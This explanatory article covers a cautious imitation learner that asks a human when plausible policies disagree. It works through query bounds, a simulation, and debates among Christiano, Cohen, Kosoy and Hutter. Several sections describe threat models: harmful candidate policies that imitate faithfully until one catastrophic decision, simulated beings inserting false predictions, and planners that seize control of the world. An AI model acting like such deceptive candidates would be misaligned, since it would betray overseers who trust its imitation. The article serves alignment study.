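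The split also depends on which models the learner can consider. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that fits a straight line to curved data, so some error remains however much data it gets. Some researchers count that error as aleatoric, because no straight line can remove it, and others count it as epistemic, because a curve could.

Even with the models fixed, researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner with two models left, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, as in BALD, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models remaining. Other researchers define it by distance from the training data, and would need to know how much data the learner had seen near the input.

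Experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), which Kirchhof and colleagues cite, strengthen the objection. They computed both kinds of uncertainty with many methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two. The supposedly distinct aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting where human labellers disagreed. An imitator that used such an estimate to decide when to ask could still end up asking about the demonstrator's randomness.

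An imitator can still decide whether to ask without settling what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. It needs to know whether another answer would change its prediction. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for choosing what to query. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty (2024)*, which calls the usual discussion incoherent, proposes a replacement that fits this purpose. It takes the learner's current uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty the learner expects to have after a given number of further answers.

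At the fork with two leaning policies, one answer lowers the entropy of the next prediction from 1 bit to 0.68, and unlimited answers at the same fork lower it to 0.47. With the single 50/50 policy, it stays at 1 bit however many answers the learner gets. The same paper found that, even in very simple models, BALD can be a poor estimate of how much entropy will fall in the long run, but it is a better guide to what the learner will gain from its next answer. This may be why BALD works better than entropy for choosing training data.

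A rule based on the expected reduction in entropy still averages over the policies, so it has the same weakness at the warning light, where one answer is expected to remove only about 0.04 bits. If the demonstrator stops, which is unlikely, entropy rises from 0.14 bits to 1 bit, even though this is the answer the imitator most needs. For safety, the better test is whether an answer would substantially change the prediction if any one of the policies in the top set were true, which is closer to what θ measures.

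In the frozen lake example, it matters whether "another answer" concerns the same episode or a new one. Suppose all of an imitator's plausible policies agree that experts go around the hidden patch on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Then θ is zero, and the imitator picks a side at random instead of asking. An expert's answer would not change its predictions for the next episode, when the patch will have moved, but it would show which side is safe now. Pair training detects the problem because both answers in a pair concern the same patch.

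The reply also doesn't remove the dependence on the candidate models. In the earlier amber-light example, where no candidate matches the demonstrator, the imitator becomes confident in the wrong policy. By then no single answer would noticeably change its prediction, so it would stop asking under any of these measures of disagreement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends checking a model against outside evidence because the model's own uncertainty can't reveal that the whole set of models is wrong. For an imitator, that evidence is the demonstrator's choices, and collecting it means sometimes asking her when every plausible policy already agrees.

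## How many questions will it ask?

The imitator asks only while the policies in its top set disagree, so the number of questions depends on how long the disagreement can last. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues puts a ceiling on this. If θₜ is the query probability at step t, then

E[ θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of actions, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The sum runs over the imitator's infinite lifetime, yet s is a fixed number that the designers could calculate in advance if they knew w. The environment does not affect s, so an imitator that drives in a quiet village has the same upper bound as one in a city that rebuilds its roads every year. Both have to learn only how the demonstrator drives.

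### What a finite sum of cubes allows

A finite sum of cubed query probabilities doesn't imply a finite number of questions. Suppose the query probability at step t is 1/√t. The cubes are 1, 0.35, 0.19 and so on, and their sum over all time is about 2.6. The sum of the query probabilities is about 2,000 over the first million steps and about 20,000 over the first hundred million, and it grows without limit. The questions do become rarer, and at the millionth step the imitator asks with a probability of one in a thousand.

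The theorem rules out asking at a fixed rate for ever. If the query probability stayed at 1 per cent, each step would add only a millionth to the sum, but the sum would eventually exceed any value of s.

A ceiling on the number of queries follows in a few lines. The expected number of queries in t steps is the expected sum of the query probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the cube of an average of such numbers is never larger than the average of their cubes. The average cube over t steps is at most s/t, so the average query probability is at most the cube root of s/t. Multiplying by t gives

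expected queries in t steps ≤ t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)

One sentence in the paper gives the growth as t² instead. That can't be the intended rate, because the imitator can make at most t queries in t steps, and the paper's inequalities give t^(2/3).

If the imitator runs a thousand times longer, the ceiling rises a hundredfold, so the permitted rate of asking falls to a tenth. For the car with three candidate policies, a prior weight of 0.25 on the true policy and an α of 0.1 give an s of 216,000 and a ceiling of 60 × t^(2/3). That allows 600,000 queries in the first million steps and 60 million in the first billion, or 6 per cent of them. For the first 216,000 steps, the ceiling is at least as high as the number of steps, so the imitator could ask at every step without exceeding it. For any values, the ceiling limits the number of queries only once t is larger than s.

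The theorem also does not determine when the questions come. Poland and Hutter (2005) explain in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that if a predictor's squared errors have a finite total, the expected number of large errors is limited and the errors tend to zero with probability 1. But a finite total gives no rate at which the errors shrink, because they need not shrink steadily. Similarly, the expected number of steps at which the imitator's query probability is at least 0.1 is at most 1,000 × s, but any of those steps may come late. A long period without questions is therefore poor evidence that the imitator has finished asking. For example, if the plausible policies differ only on how she drives in snow, and the first snow falls in the tenth year, the query probability can be zero until then and then jump.

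Asking rarely is of little use unless the imitator also acts as the demonstrator would. An imitator that has discarded the true policy and kept a single wrong one never asks anything, so it easily satisfies Theorem 1.

Theorem 3 puts a ceiling on the imitator's error. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum rule keeps each of the imitator's action probabilities at or below the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's probabilities add up to 1, and the imitator's fall short of that total by exactly θ. A ceiling on the cubes of θ therefore also applies to the cubes of the imitator's error. The only change is that s must be divided by 1 − α/w, because the result is conditional on the true policy never leaving the top set. If α is a hundredth of w, this raises the ceiling by about 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues describe the imitator's policy as converging to the demonstrator's "in mean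 cube".

### Where the cubes come from

A learner that only watches has a much stronger guarantee, which Poland and Hutter credit to Solomonoff. The expected sum of its squared errors is at most ln(1/w). The proof of Theorem 1 weakens the guarantee at several steps as it moves from that setting to the imitator's.

The argument starts with a learner that sees every action the demonstrator takes. This learner averages only the n policies with the highest posterior weights, rather than all the candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of its squared errors is at most 6/w + 3. They adapted the method from Poland and Hutter, who studied the case where n is 1 and the learner follows the single policy with the highest weight. Leaving out the low-ranked candidates makes the bound much larger. If w is one in a million, the bound is 13.8 for the full average and about six million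 for the average of the top n.

The ceiling is large because the proof re-ranks the policies. It scores each possible record by summing weight times probability over the n policies that fit that record best. If the sum included all the policies, the scores of a record's possible continuations would add up to the record's own score, as probabilities should. Because the proof picks the best n again for each continuation, they can add up to more.

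Suppose one policy always turns left and another always turns right, each with weight 1/2, and n is 1. Before any data, the best score is 1/2. After a left turn, the left-turning policy scores 1/2, and after a right turn, the right-turning policy scores 1/2. These two scores add up to 1, twice the starting score.

The expected total of the relative excesses is at most 1/w, because the scores of all records of a given length never add up to more than 1 and no record's score falls below w times its true probability. This is why the ceiling contains 1/w rather than a logarithm.

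The proof then uses the bounds on the averages to bound the error of each policy. The average of the top n policies is a blend of the average of the top n − 1 and the n-th policy. If both averages are close to the truth, the n-th policy must be close too, unless its share of the blend is so small that its errors barely affect the average. Each policy in the top set has a share of at least α, so its error can be larger than those of the averages by a factor of order 1/α. For example, if both averages are within 0.01 of the true probability and the policy's share is 0.1, the policy can be wrong by at most 0.19. Squaring the errors turns the factor into 1/α², and summing over as many as 1/α policies multiplies it by another 1/α. The squared errors of all the policies in the top set therefore total at most α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

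Each action's minimum probability is the prediction of some policy in the top set, so the minimum also converges to the true probability. The gaps between the true probabilities and the minimums add up to θ. Combining the |A| gaps into one number multiplies the upper bound by |A|. So for a learner that sees every action, the expected sum of θ² is at most s.

But the imitator sees the demonstrator act only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. To account for this, Cohen and colleagues apply the result to the whole record, including who acted at each step. The candidates all make the same predictions about whether the imitator will ask, what it will do by itself and how the environment will respond. They differ only in their predictions of the demonstrator's answers, so the errors the theorem counts can arise only when the imitator asks. Each step therefore contributes θ × θ² = θ³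 instead of θ².

The extra factor makes sense because when two policies differ less, the imitator needs more answers to tell them apart and also asks less often. As a rough calculation, distinguishing two policies whose probabilities differ by 0.1 takes something like 100 answers, and more if α is very small. An imitator that asks at one step in ten takes 1,000 steps to collect them. If the policies differ by only 0.01, it needs 10,000 answers and asks at one step in a hundred, so it takes a million steps.

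### The travel-agency simulation

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in one small simulation, the travel agency where the demonstrator sets four restaurant features for each of three clients. For each of the twelve client-and-feature pairs, a candidate policy sets the probability that she asks for the feature at 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, candidates, including the true policy.

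A run lasts 32,768 steps. At each step, one client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the other two with probability 1/16; otherwise there is nothing to do. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other combination of probabilities as under the one the client wants. For example, a client who insists on a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without one.

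With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run over 20 runs with different random seeds, or about 1.5 per cent of all steps. No client quit in any of the runs.

A short calculation approximates the number of queries. Suppose a client wants vegetarian options two-thirds of the time, but under a rival policy the figure is one-third. The odds favoring the true policy over the rival double each time the demonstrator asks for vegetarian options and halve each time she doesn't. She asks for them two-thirds of the time, so three answers produce one net doubling on average. The rival leaves the top set when it is about 10¹⁴ times less likely than the true policy, which takes between 46 and 47 doublings, or about 140 answers. For three clients who each have a feature of this kind, the imitator would need about 420 answers, and somewhat more if it has to wait for each client's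 slowest feature.

For example, in the paper's snapshot of one run at step 1,000, one rival policy was about four million times less likely than the true one. It was still in the top set, and it still lowered the probability of a recommendation that the demonstrator would often have made.

The simulation is an easy case for the imitator. Any two policies that differ about a client differ by at least 1/3 on some feature, so when that client needs a restaurant, the query probability is either zero or at least 1/3. The theorem's ceiling is so high because it allows for small disagreements that resolve slowly, and these never occur here. Once the top set agrees about all three clients, the imitator stops asking, so running the simulation for longer would add no queries. By the same arithmetic, this should happen within roughly the first quarter of a run.

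The simulation also doesn't test what happens when mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations. The client who needs a restaurant next is random, and the right answer depends only on who the client is. A bad recommendation can lose a client, but it can't put the imitator in an unfamiliar situation, as drifting onto the verge does to a driver. No clients were lost in the 20 runs, which included 60 client relationships, but that result is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues report no runs with an imitator that follows the best single policy or the posterior average, so the simulation doesn't show how much the minimum rule contributed to keeping the clients.

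### The theorem's ceiling for the same run

The simulation has 17 actions, namely the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If all the candidates start with equal weight, w is 1/531,441. The theorem then gives

s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

expected queries ≤ 32,768^(2/3) × s^(1/3) ≈ 1,024 × 6 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹

The imitator asked about 487 times, and it could not have asked more than 32,768 times. A ceiling of 6 × 10¹⁹ is correct, but it is too far above that maximum to tell us anything about this run. The ceiling would rule out some number of questions only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

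The tiny α only partly explains why the ceiling is so high. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, and here they set it more than eight orders below. Raising α to 10⁻⁹ would still limit the chance of ever losing the true policy to about one in 2,000, but the ceiling would be about 6 × 10¹⁴. Even if α were as large as w, which would remove the guarantee of keeping the true policy, the ceiling would be about 3 × 10¹¹, or ten million times the number of steps.

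The ceiling also overstates how many more queries extra caution requires. Lowering α from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁴ multiplies the ceiling by 100,000. In the travel agency, though, a rival policy would have to fall behind by about 47 doublings instead of 30, so the number of queries should rise by a little over half. When policies differ clearly and often, the number of queries grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α.

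Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that queries "rapidly diminish in frequency". The simulation fits that description. Theorem 1 alone supports a weaker claim, that the query probability tends to zero, with a total limit so high that no realistic system would run long enough to reach it.

### Four powers of the prior weight

The formula for s contains w only once, as 24/w, but w also affects s through α. The designers must choose an α smaller than w to have any guarantee of keeping the true policy in the top set, so α⁻³ is larger than w⁻³. Multiplying α⁻³ by 24/w makes the ceiling grow at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this growth "effectively quartic" and describe it as a weakness of their approach.

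Suppose there are two actions and the designers always set α to a hundredth of w. Then s is about 5 × 10¹⁵ when w is 0.01 and about 5 × 10¹⁹, ten thousand times as large, when w is 0.001. The upper bound on queries in a given number of steps grows only with the cube root of s, so it rises by a factor of about 22 for each tenfold fall in w.

One of the four powers comes from using the top few policies instead of the full average, and Poland and Hutter showed that a total error proportional to 1/w can occur for the best single policy. The other three come from α, through the steps that turn a statement about averages into one about every policy in the top set. Cohen and colleagues give no example in which an imitator needs as many queries as the bound allows. They call their route to the proof "fairly circuitous" and say it was the only one they found. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment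 Problem*, the 2021 post about the paper, Cohen wrote that the bounds could probably be made much tighter. Cohen and colleagues are more guarded in the published version. They do not know whether extra assumptions would allow a better rate, and they think they may have missed a stronger result that needs no extra assumptions.

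## How much does the prior weight of the true human policy matter?

The upper bound in Theorem 1 grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Some of that growth may come from the method of proof, but a better proof could not remove the dependence on w entirely. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which a cautious learner needs about 1/w queries, even if the demonstrator is deterministic.

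### A separate question for every candidate

In Christiano's case, the learner has N candidate policies of equal weight, so w is 1/N. It faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. One candidate is the true policy. Each of the others errs twice: once on a decision where it is the only one to err, and once on a decision where all the wrong candidates make the same catastrophic error. With four candidates, the predictions could look like this:

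| Candidate | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | drive on | drive on | stop | drive on |
| B | stop | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| C | drive on | stop | drive on | drive on |
| D | drive on | drive on | drive on | stop |

Driving on at decision 3 causes a crash, and only A predicts that the demonstrator will stop there. But the imitator doesn't know that A is the true policy. On every decision, three of the four candidates predict that she will drive on and one predicts that she will stop, so the imitator can't tell in advance that decision 3 is different. If it always follows the majority, it crashes, and if it always follows the minority, it stops three times when she would have driven on.

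The imitator can avoid both errors by asking. The demonstrator's first two answers eliminate B and C, and her third eliminates D. With a thousand candidates, the imitator needs up to 999 queries, or about 500 on average if the catastrophic error is equally likely at any decision. To keep the chance of a crash below 1 per cent whichever decision is the dangerous one, an imitator that otherwise follows the majority has to ask with a probability of at least 99 per cent whenever the remaining candidates disagree.

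Hutter's logarithmic bound on prediction errors still holds here. A learner that only watched, and predicted whatever most of the surviving candidates predicted, would make at most one mistake in the whole series. For the imitator, though, that one mistake is the crash, and preventing it can take as many questions as there are candidates.

Cohen replied that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because the demonstrator's earlier answers will have eliminated some of the wrong candidates, but he accepted the conclusion anyway.

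Christiano worried that 1/w could be enormous. He guessed that the w of a realistic model of a person is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Under a prior based on program length, that corresponds to a program of 10¹⁴ bits, or about 12.5 terabytes. The number of queries in his case would then have about 30 trillion digits.

### Many candidates fail early

Cohen called Christiano's case, in which the wrong candidates fail one at a time, "pretty preposterous" as a description of how a learner would start out. He argued that real candidates would mostly fail in large groups, because most of them are bad models of the person. For example, he expected at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one to predict a different paragraph from the one he was writing, so a learner that saw his paragraph could discard those models all at once.

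If each answer multiplies the true policy's weight by a constant factor, the number of answers needed to reach a given weight grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. Suppose the imitator starts with about a million (2²⁰) candidates of equal weight, and each answer eliminates half of those that remain. Each answer then doubles the true policy's weight, so 19 answers raise it from about one in a million to one half.

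For Christiano's estimate of w, even the logarithm is large. Halving the candidates 10¹⁴ times at one answer per second would take about three million years. The logarithmic phase is therefore short only if each answer eliminates far more than half of the candidates, as a paragraph-long answer might, or if the learner starts with a lot of other information about people. Christiano assumed something like the latter when he wrote that designers would first want to condition on relevant facts until the true policy had an acceptable probability.

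Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest having the demonstrator make the first N decisions herself, then using the posterior weights at that point as the new prior in the analysis. If many candidates disagree with her during those steps, the true policy's weight grows exponentially. To get the full reduction in the ceiling on queries, the designers would also have to raise α, which requires an estimate of the new w.

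The paper also describes an extreme case in which the initial run hardly helps. Many candidates of similar weight almost agree with the true policy, but one disagrees at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. Each answer eliminates only one candidate, so with a million candidates, the true policy's weight is still about one in a million after 19 answers. This is close to Christiano's case, and a million steps of initial queries would take no fewer queries than asking later.

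Such candidates can survive the logarithmic phase because they model the person well on ordinary decisions. Christiano argued that the phase must end if there are any harmful candidates, meaning ones that predict her well until some decision on which following them would do serious damage. He wanted a theorem that covered the whole process, including the phase that matters most in practice. Cohen agreed that such a theorem would be worth having, but said it might be hard to formalise except by writing down Christiano's informal argument and calling it "Assumption 2".

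Cohen mainly argued that the original w stops mattering once the logarithmic phase ends. By then, the remaining candidates are all competent models of the demonstrator, and the true policy's weight depends on how it compares with the harmful ones. He did not think it would be "very bad" if the number of queries grew in proportion to the ratio between them, plus the logarithm of 1/w.

The number of harmful candidates can matter more than their weight. Cohen noted that one query is enough to interrupt a single harmful candidate, even if it has n times the weight of the true policy. He also expected many harmful candidates to err on the same decisions, because some decisions matter more than others, so a single answer would eliminate them all. Christiano doubted that their errors would coincide often enough to keep the number of queries from growing linearly.

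Christiano asked how many queries the learner needs in total, while Cohen cared about the long-run percentage of steps that involve a query. If the candidates disagree on only one decision in a thousand, an imitator that asks whenever they disagree would make a million queries over a billion steps, but it would still make 99.9 per cent of the decisions itself.

### Kosoy's rule for asking less often

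Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* under which the number of queries to the demonstrator depends directly on the ratio Cohen had in mind. She assumed that each decision has two options, 0 and 1, and that every candidate predicts with certainty. The true policy has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every candidate with a weight below δ. The harmful candidates together have a weight of at most ε, and the designers have to know both δ and ε.

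At each decision, the learner adds up the prior weights of the candidates that her answers have not yet contradicted. Let p₀ be the total for those that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The rule is:

- If p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or p₁ is zero, choose 0.
- If p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or p₀ is zero, choose 1.
- Otherwise, ask.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01. If the two sides have weights of 0.50 and 0.30, the learner follows the heavier side. Even if every harmful candidate were on that side, removing them would leave it with at least 0.49, so it would still be heavier. If the weights are 0.304 and 0.300, the harmful candidates could determine which side is heavier, so the learner asks. Kosoy assumed that any predictor built only from harmless candidates is safe, although she wanted a formal justification. She also assumed that asking never makes a safe course of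 action unsafe.

The number of queries follows in two stages. Let P be the total weight of the surviving candidates. The learner asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so neither side can have more than (P + ε)/2. The demonstrator's answer eliminates one side completely. Hence

P after the answer ≤ (P + ε)/2

Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which P exceeds ε. Since P starts at no more than 1, it falls to at most 2ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries.

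In the second stage, halving no longer gives a useful bound, but few candidates remain. Each has a weight of at least δ, so a total weight of 2ε has room for at most 2ε/δ of them. The learner asks only when both sides have at least one candidate, so every answer eliminates at least one. Adding the two stages gives

queries ≤ about log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

Kosoy states the result without the constants, as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates of equal weight and at most 100 are harmful. Then δ is 0.00001 and ε is 0.001, so the learner needs at most about 10 queries in the first stage and 200 in the second. If the number of queries were of order 1/δ, it would be about 100,000.

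The rule saves queries by letting the learner act without asking when candidates with a minority of the weight disagree, but the true policy can be among them. If candidates with 90 per cent of the weight predict that an email should begin with "Hello" and the rest, including the true policy, predict "Dear", the learner writes "Hello" without asking. It therefore gets no correction and may do the same for ever. This is harmless by assumption, but it is not accurate imitation. Under Cohen and colleagues' minimum rule, the learner would ask if both kinds of candidate were in the top set. Kosoy's learner asks about every disagreement only when the surviving candidates' total weight is ε or less.

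The rule gives no advantage in Christiano's case. All the candidates but one are harmful, so ε is (N − 1)/N, ε/δ is N − 1, and the bound is again of order N. The rule helps when harmful candidates have a small share of the prior and the true policy's share is not too much smaller than theirs.

### Randomness and harmful combinations

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and a deterministic demonstrator. If the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random, he expected the number to be of order (ε/δ)², because harmful candidates could then differ from the true policy by small shifts in probability. With an ε/δ of 100, that is roughly 10,000 queries instead of 100.

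He gave no derivation. A square is plausible, because halving the difference between two policies' probabilities roughly quadruples the answers needed to tell them apart. Cohen was less sure than Kosoy that the extension was a technicality. He pointed out that a series of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen when every probability is 0 or 1.

Kosoy herself had identified a more basic gap in an earlier comment, where she considered assuming that it is safe to follow any harmless candidate at any moment, and called this "cheating". A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless candidate. Suppose one careful driver would overtake a slow lorry and another would stay behind it. Either policy is safe if followed throughout, but a learner that pulls out like the first driver and then brakes like the second could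 end up stationary in the oncoming lane.

As a replacement, Kosoy suggested assuming that every dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that a program for the strategy would need many extra bits even if it could build on the demonstrator's policy. Mixtures of harmless behaviour would then be safe as long as the rule that mixes them is simple. She offered this as a direction for a proof but did not write the proof.

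Christiano also raised two practical problems. The first was that if an efficient learner would normally run only its best candidate, running enough candidates for Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation required by ε/δ. Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible candidates at once, but had no such algorithm. The second problem was that waiting for an answer may not always be safe, since many systems following the same rule might all stop to ask at the same time.

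### Are harmful candidates rare?

Kosoy's bound now depends entirely on ε/δ. Christiano gave "significant probability" to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A demonstrator who answered a billion questions a second would need about 40 trillion years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ of them. If the prior is based on program length, a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ requires only that the shortest effective harmful program be 100 bits shorter than the shortest program for the true policy. In models a trillion bits long, that is a difference of one part in ten billion. Christiano would be surprised if the two lengths were closer than that, unless a model's skills and its values were very cleanly separated.

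Cohen's best guess was the opposite, that a harmful program is longer than an accurate model of the person. To predict her correctly most of the time, the harmful program has to work out what she would do, and it also has to determine when to depart from that prediction. Without the second part, it would be an accurate model of her, which should be shorter.

Christiano answered that part of a computation can be longer than the program that produces it. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π. A short program could also generate a detailed simulation of a person and then run it, although the simulation written out by itself would be longer than the program. Cohen could reply that a harmless program can also use this short generator, and Christiano accepted that the whole dispute depended on whether that is true. If it always is, he added, designers need no special rule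 for asking, because they can use the shortest program that fits the data.

He also argued that if a harmful program is 100 bits shorter than the true policy's program, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ harmful programs no longer than the true one, because padding the short program with extra bits produces that many variants. Cohen accepted this. However, the effect on queries depends on what the extra bits do. If they do nothing, all the variants make the same predictions, and one answer eliminates them together. The variants need separate answers only if the extra bits change which decision each one gets wrong.

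In a 2016 essay, Christiano gave a more specific argument that harmful programs could be short. A program can predict a person by simulating the physical world, but it must also specify where in that world to find her. Kosoy called the instructions for this "bridge rules". Another program could simulate a different world, in which intelligent beings try to influence ours by predicting the people whose decisions matter. If the beings consider only one place in a billion important enough to predict, this program needs about 30 fewer bits to specify the location. But the beings can later insert a false prediction.

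Kosoy at first rejected this argument, then accepted that a hypothesis of this kind could shorten the bridge rules a great deal. She proposed changing the prior so that shorter bridge rules would gain little prior weight. The new prior would still favour short programs for the laws of physics. For the bridge rules, it would draw a simple machine at random, usually one with many internal states, so that even long rules would be penalised little if they were easy to compute. Christiano found the approach "scary" because any remaining flaw in the prior could favour harmful programs, although he granted that it would make ε/δ manageably small. Kosoy expected most flaws to raise or lower ε and δ together and leave the ratio about the same.

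### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to Christiano's essay and to five other arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, whereas one that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a person.

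This is a strong argument about typical behaviour, but it doesn't by itself exclude Christiano's hard case, where every wrong candidate imitates the demonstrator almost perfectly and the damage comes from one decision in N. The more detailed replies are relevant to that case because several include the claim that harmful programs need extra bits.

In reply to the 2016 essay, Cohen and Hutter compare three ways in which a program could account for records of human behaviour:

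1. It describes how the Earth works, and then where on Earth the records come from.
2. It describes what makes a world important and open to influence, then which of those worlds is the Earth, and then where on Earth the records come from.
3. It does the same as the second program, but instead of describing such worlds directly, it simulates intelligent beings who choose one of them and broadcast its records.

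The second program also gets the saving that Christiano identified, and it contains no beings that could insert false predictions. All three programs still have to specify the location within the chosen world. The third is therefore shorter than the second only if describing the beings and their scheme takes fewer bits than describing important worlds directly. Cohen and Hutter consider this very unlikely because the beings would have to be intelligent and willing to spend resources on a plan whose success they could never verify, and describing each of these traits takes more bits. They add that if the third kind of explanation were the simplest, people should also believe it about their own lifetime of observations. Kosoy made a related argument in 2021 and later marked it as wrong.

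They make a similar point about an argument from David Krueger, another AI researcher, that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers short programs might therefore choose the first, and the best possible way might involve taking over the world. But a candidate has to account for the whole record. One that predicts human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few special ones needs extra bits to list the exceptions, so it has less prior weight than one that predicts human behaviour throughout.

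A third reply concerns planning routines inside the imitator. To predict a person well, the program may need to decide which calculations are worth doing, and a routine that makes such decisions could in theory seek resources in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter argue that the routine needs to represent only how its choices affect the calculation. A program that also represented how they affect the Earth would be longer and would not predict any better.

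These comparisons make it plausible that harmful programs are longer than harmless ones, but Cohen and Hutter do not measure the length of any program, and the number of queries is extremely sensitive to program length. If the combined prior weight of the harmful candidates is 10 bits greater than that of the true policy, ε/δ is about a thousand, and a demonstrator could answer that many questions in a few days. At 30 bits, it is about a billion. Informally comparing how simple two ideas are can't reliably detect a difference of 20 bits between programs a trillion bits long, and changing the programming language could shift their lengths by more than that. Both sides therefore hedge their claims. Cohen and Hutter put "probably" in their title, and they note that Christiano considers his own argument possibly correct, rather than likely, for the AI systems that people will actually build.

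## How closely do events follow what the human would have done?

Cohen and colleagues distinguish the immediate aim of imitation, which is to choose actions as the demonstrator would, from its purpose, which is for events to unfold as they would have if she had acted the whole time. Similarly, a company that lets a program answer its sales emails cares less about any single email than about whether its clients stay. A guarantee about events is harder to get because small errors in single actions can add up.

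Suppose the demonstrator never drives across a solid white line, while an imitator crosses it with probability 1/t at each step t from the second onwards. At step 1,000, that probability is one in a thousand. But the probability that the imitator has not crossed the line in t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (t − 1)/t, which equals 1/t. After 1,000 steps, the chance that it has crossed at least once is therefore 99.9 per cent.

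Theorem 3, the ceiling on the cubes of the imitator's errors, is a guarantee about single actions. Let the gap gₜ be the total difference, over all actions, between the imitator's own probabilities and the demonstrator's at step t. If the true policy never leaves the top set,

E[ g₁³ + g₂³ + g₃³ + … ] ≤ s / (1 − α/w)

where s is the constant from Theorem 1. The gaps must therefore tend to zero. The imitator that crosses the line would still satisfy this inequality, because the cubes of its gaps add up to less than 2. To rule it out, the proof needs another property of the minimum rule, which is that the imitator's errors all have the same sign.

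### From one action to a whole history

Let d be the demonstrator's probability for some action and m the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. While the true policy is in the top set, m ≤ d. The imitator takes the action itself with probability m. It also asks with probability θ, and she then takes the action with probability d. The total is

m + θd ≤ d + θd = (1 + θ)d

In the driving example with α = 0.1, the two policies in the top set turn right with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and θ is 0.3. Suppose the first policy is the demonstrator's. The imitator itself turns right with probability 0.1, the same as if she always drove, and her answers to queries add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The total, 0.13, is exactly at the limit of 1.3 times her probability. The probability of a left turn falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

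The probability of a whole history is a product of the probabilities of its actions and observations. Dividing the history's probability under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator cancels the observations, provided that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Only the actions are left:

P(history, imitator) / P(history, demonstrator) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) … (1 + θₜ)

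An event such as "the client leaves within a year" is a set of histories. If the product stays below some number in every one of those histories, the event is at most that many times as likely under the imitator as under the human demonstrator.

The guarantee is strong when the imitator soon stops asking. If θ is 0.3 for ten steps and zero afterwards, the product is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator then has at most a 14-in-a-million chance under the imitator, however long the run lasts. If θ stays at 0.3 for a hundred steps, the product is about 250 billion and gives no useful limit for that event.

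### Total divergence over time

Theorem 4 turns the same inequality into a limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions over histories. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest thinking of such a divergence as evidence. If someone wondered which of two policies was acting, and the first one was, the divergence is the average amount of evidence she would get for the right answer. For the first t steps,

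KL(imitator‖demonstrator) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The proof writes the divergence over the whole history as the sum of the expected divergences at each step. No action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, so the average log-ratio at a step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. The expected sum of the θs is at most t^(2/3) s^(1/3), as in the bound on the number of queries. The bound also has terms containing α/w because the theorem covers only runs in which the true policy stays in the top set.

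The limit on total divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average divergence per step tends to zero. The total may still grow without bound, so the theorem leaves open whether someone who watched for long enough could tell that the imitator was acting instead of the human.

The proof replaces the divergence at each step with θ, which is often an overestimate. In the driving example, the car turns right with probability 0.13 instead of 0.10, so the divergence is only 0.005, but θ is 0.3. The two are closer when a rival policy never takes an action that the demonstrator occasionally takes. If she turns right with probability 0.1 and a rival in the top set never does, θ is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.07.

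### Why the direction matters

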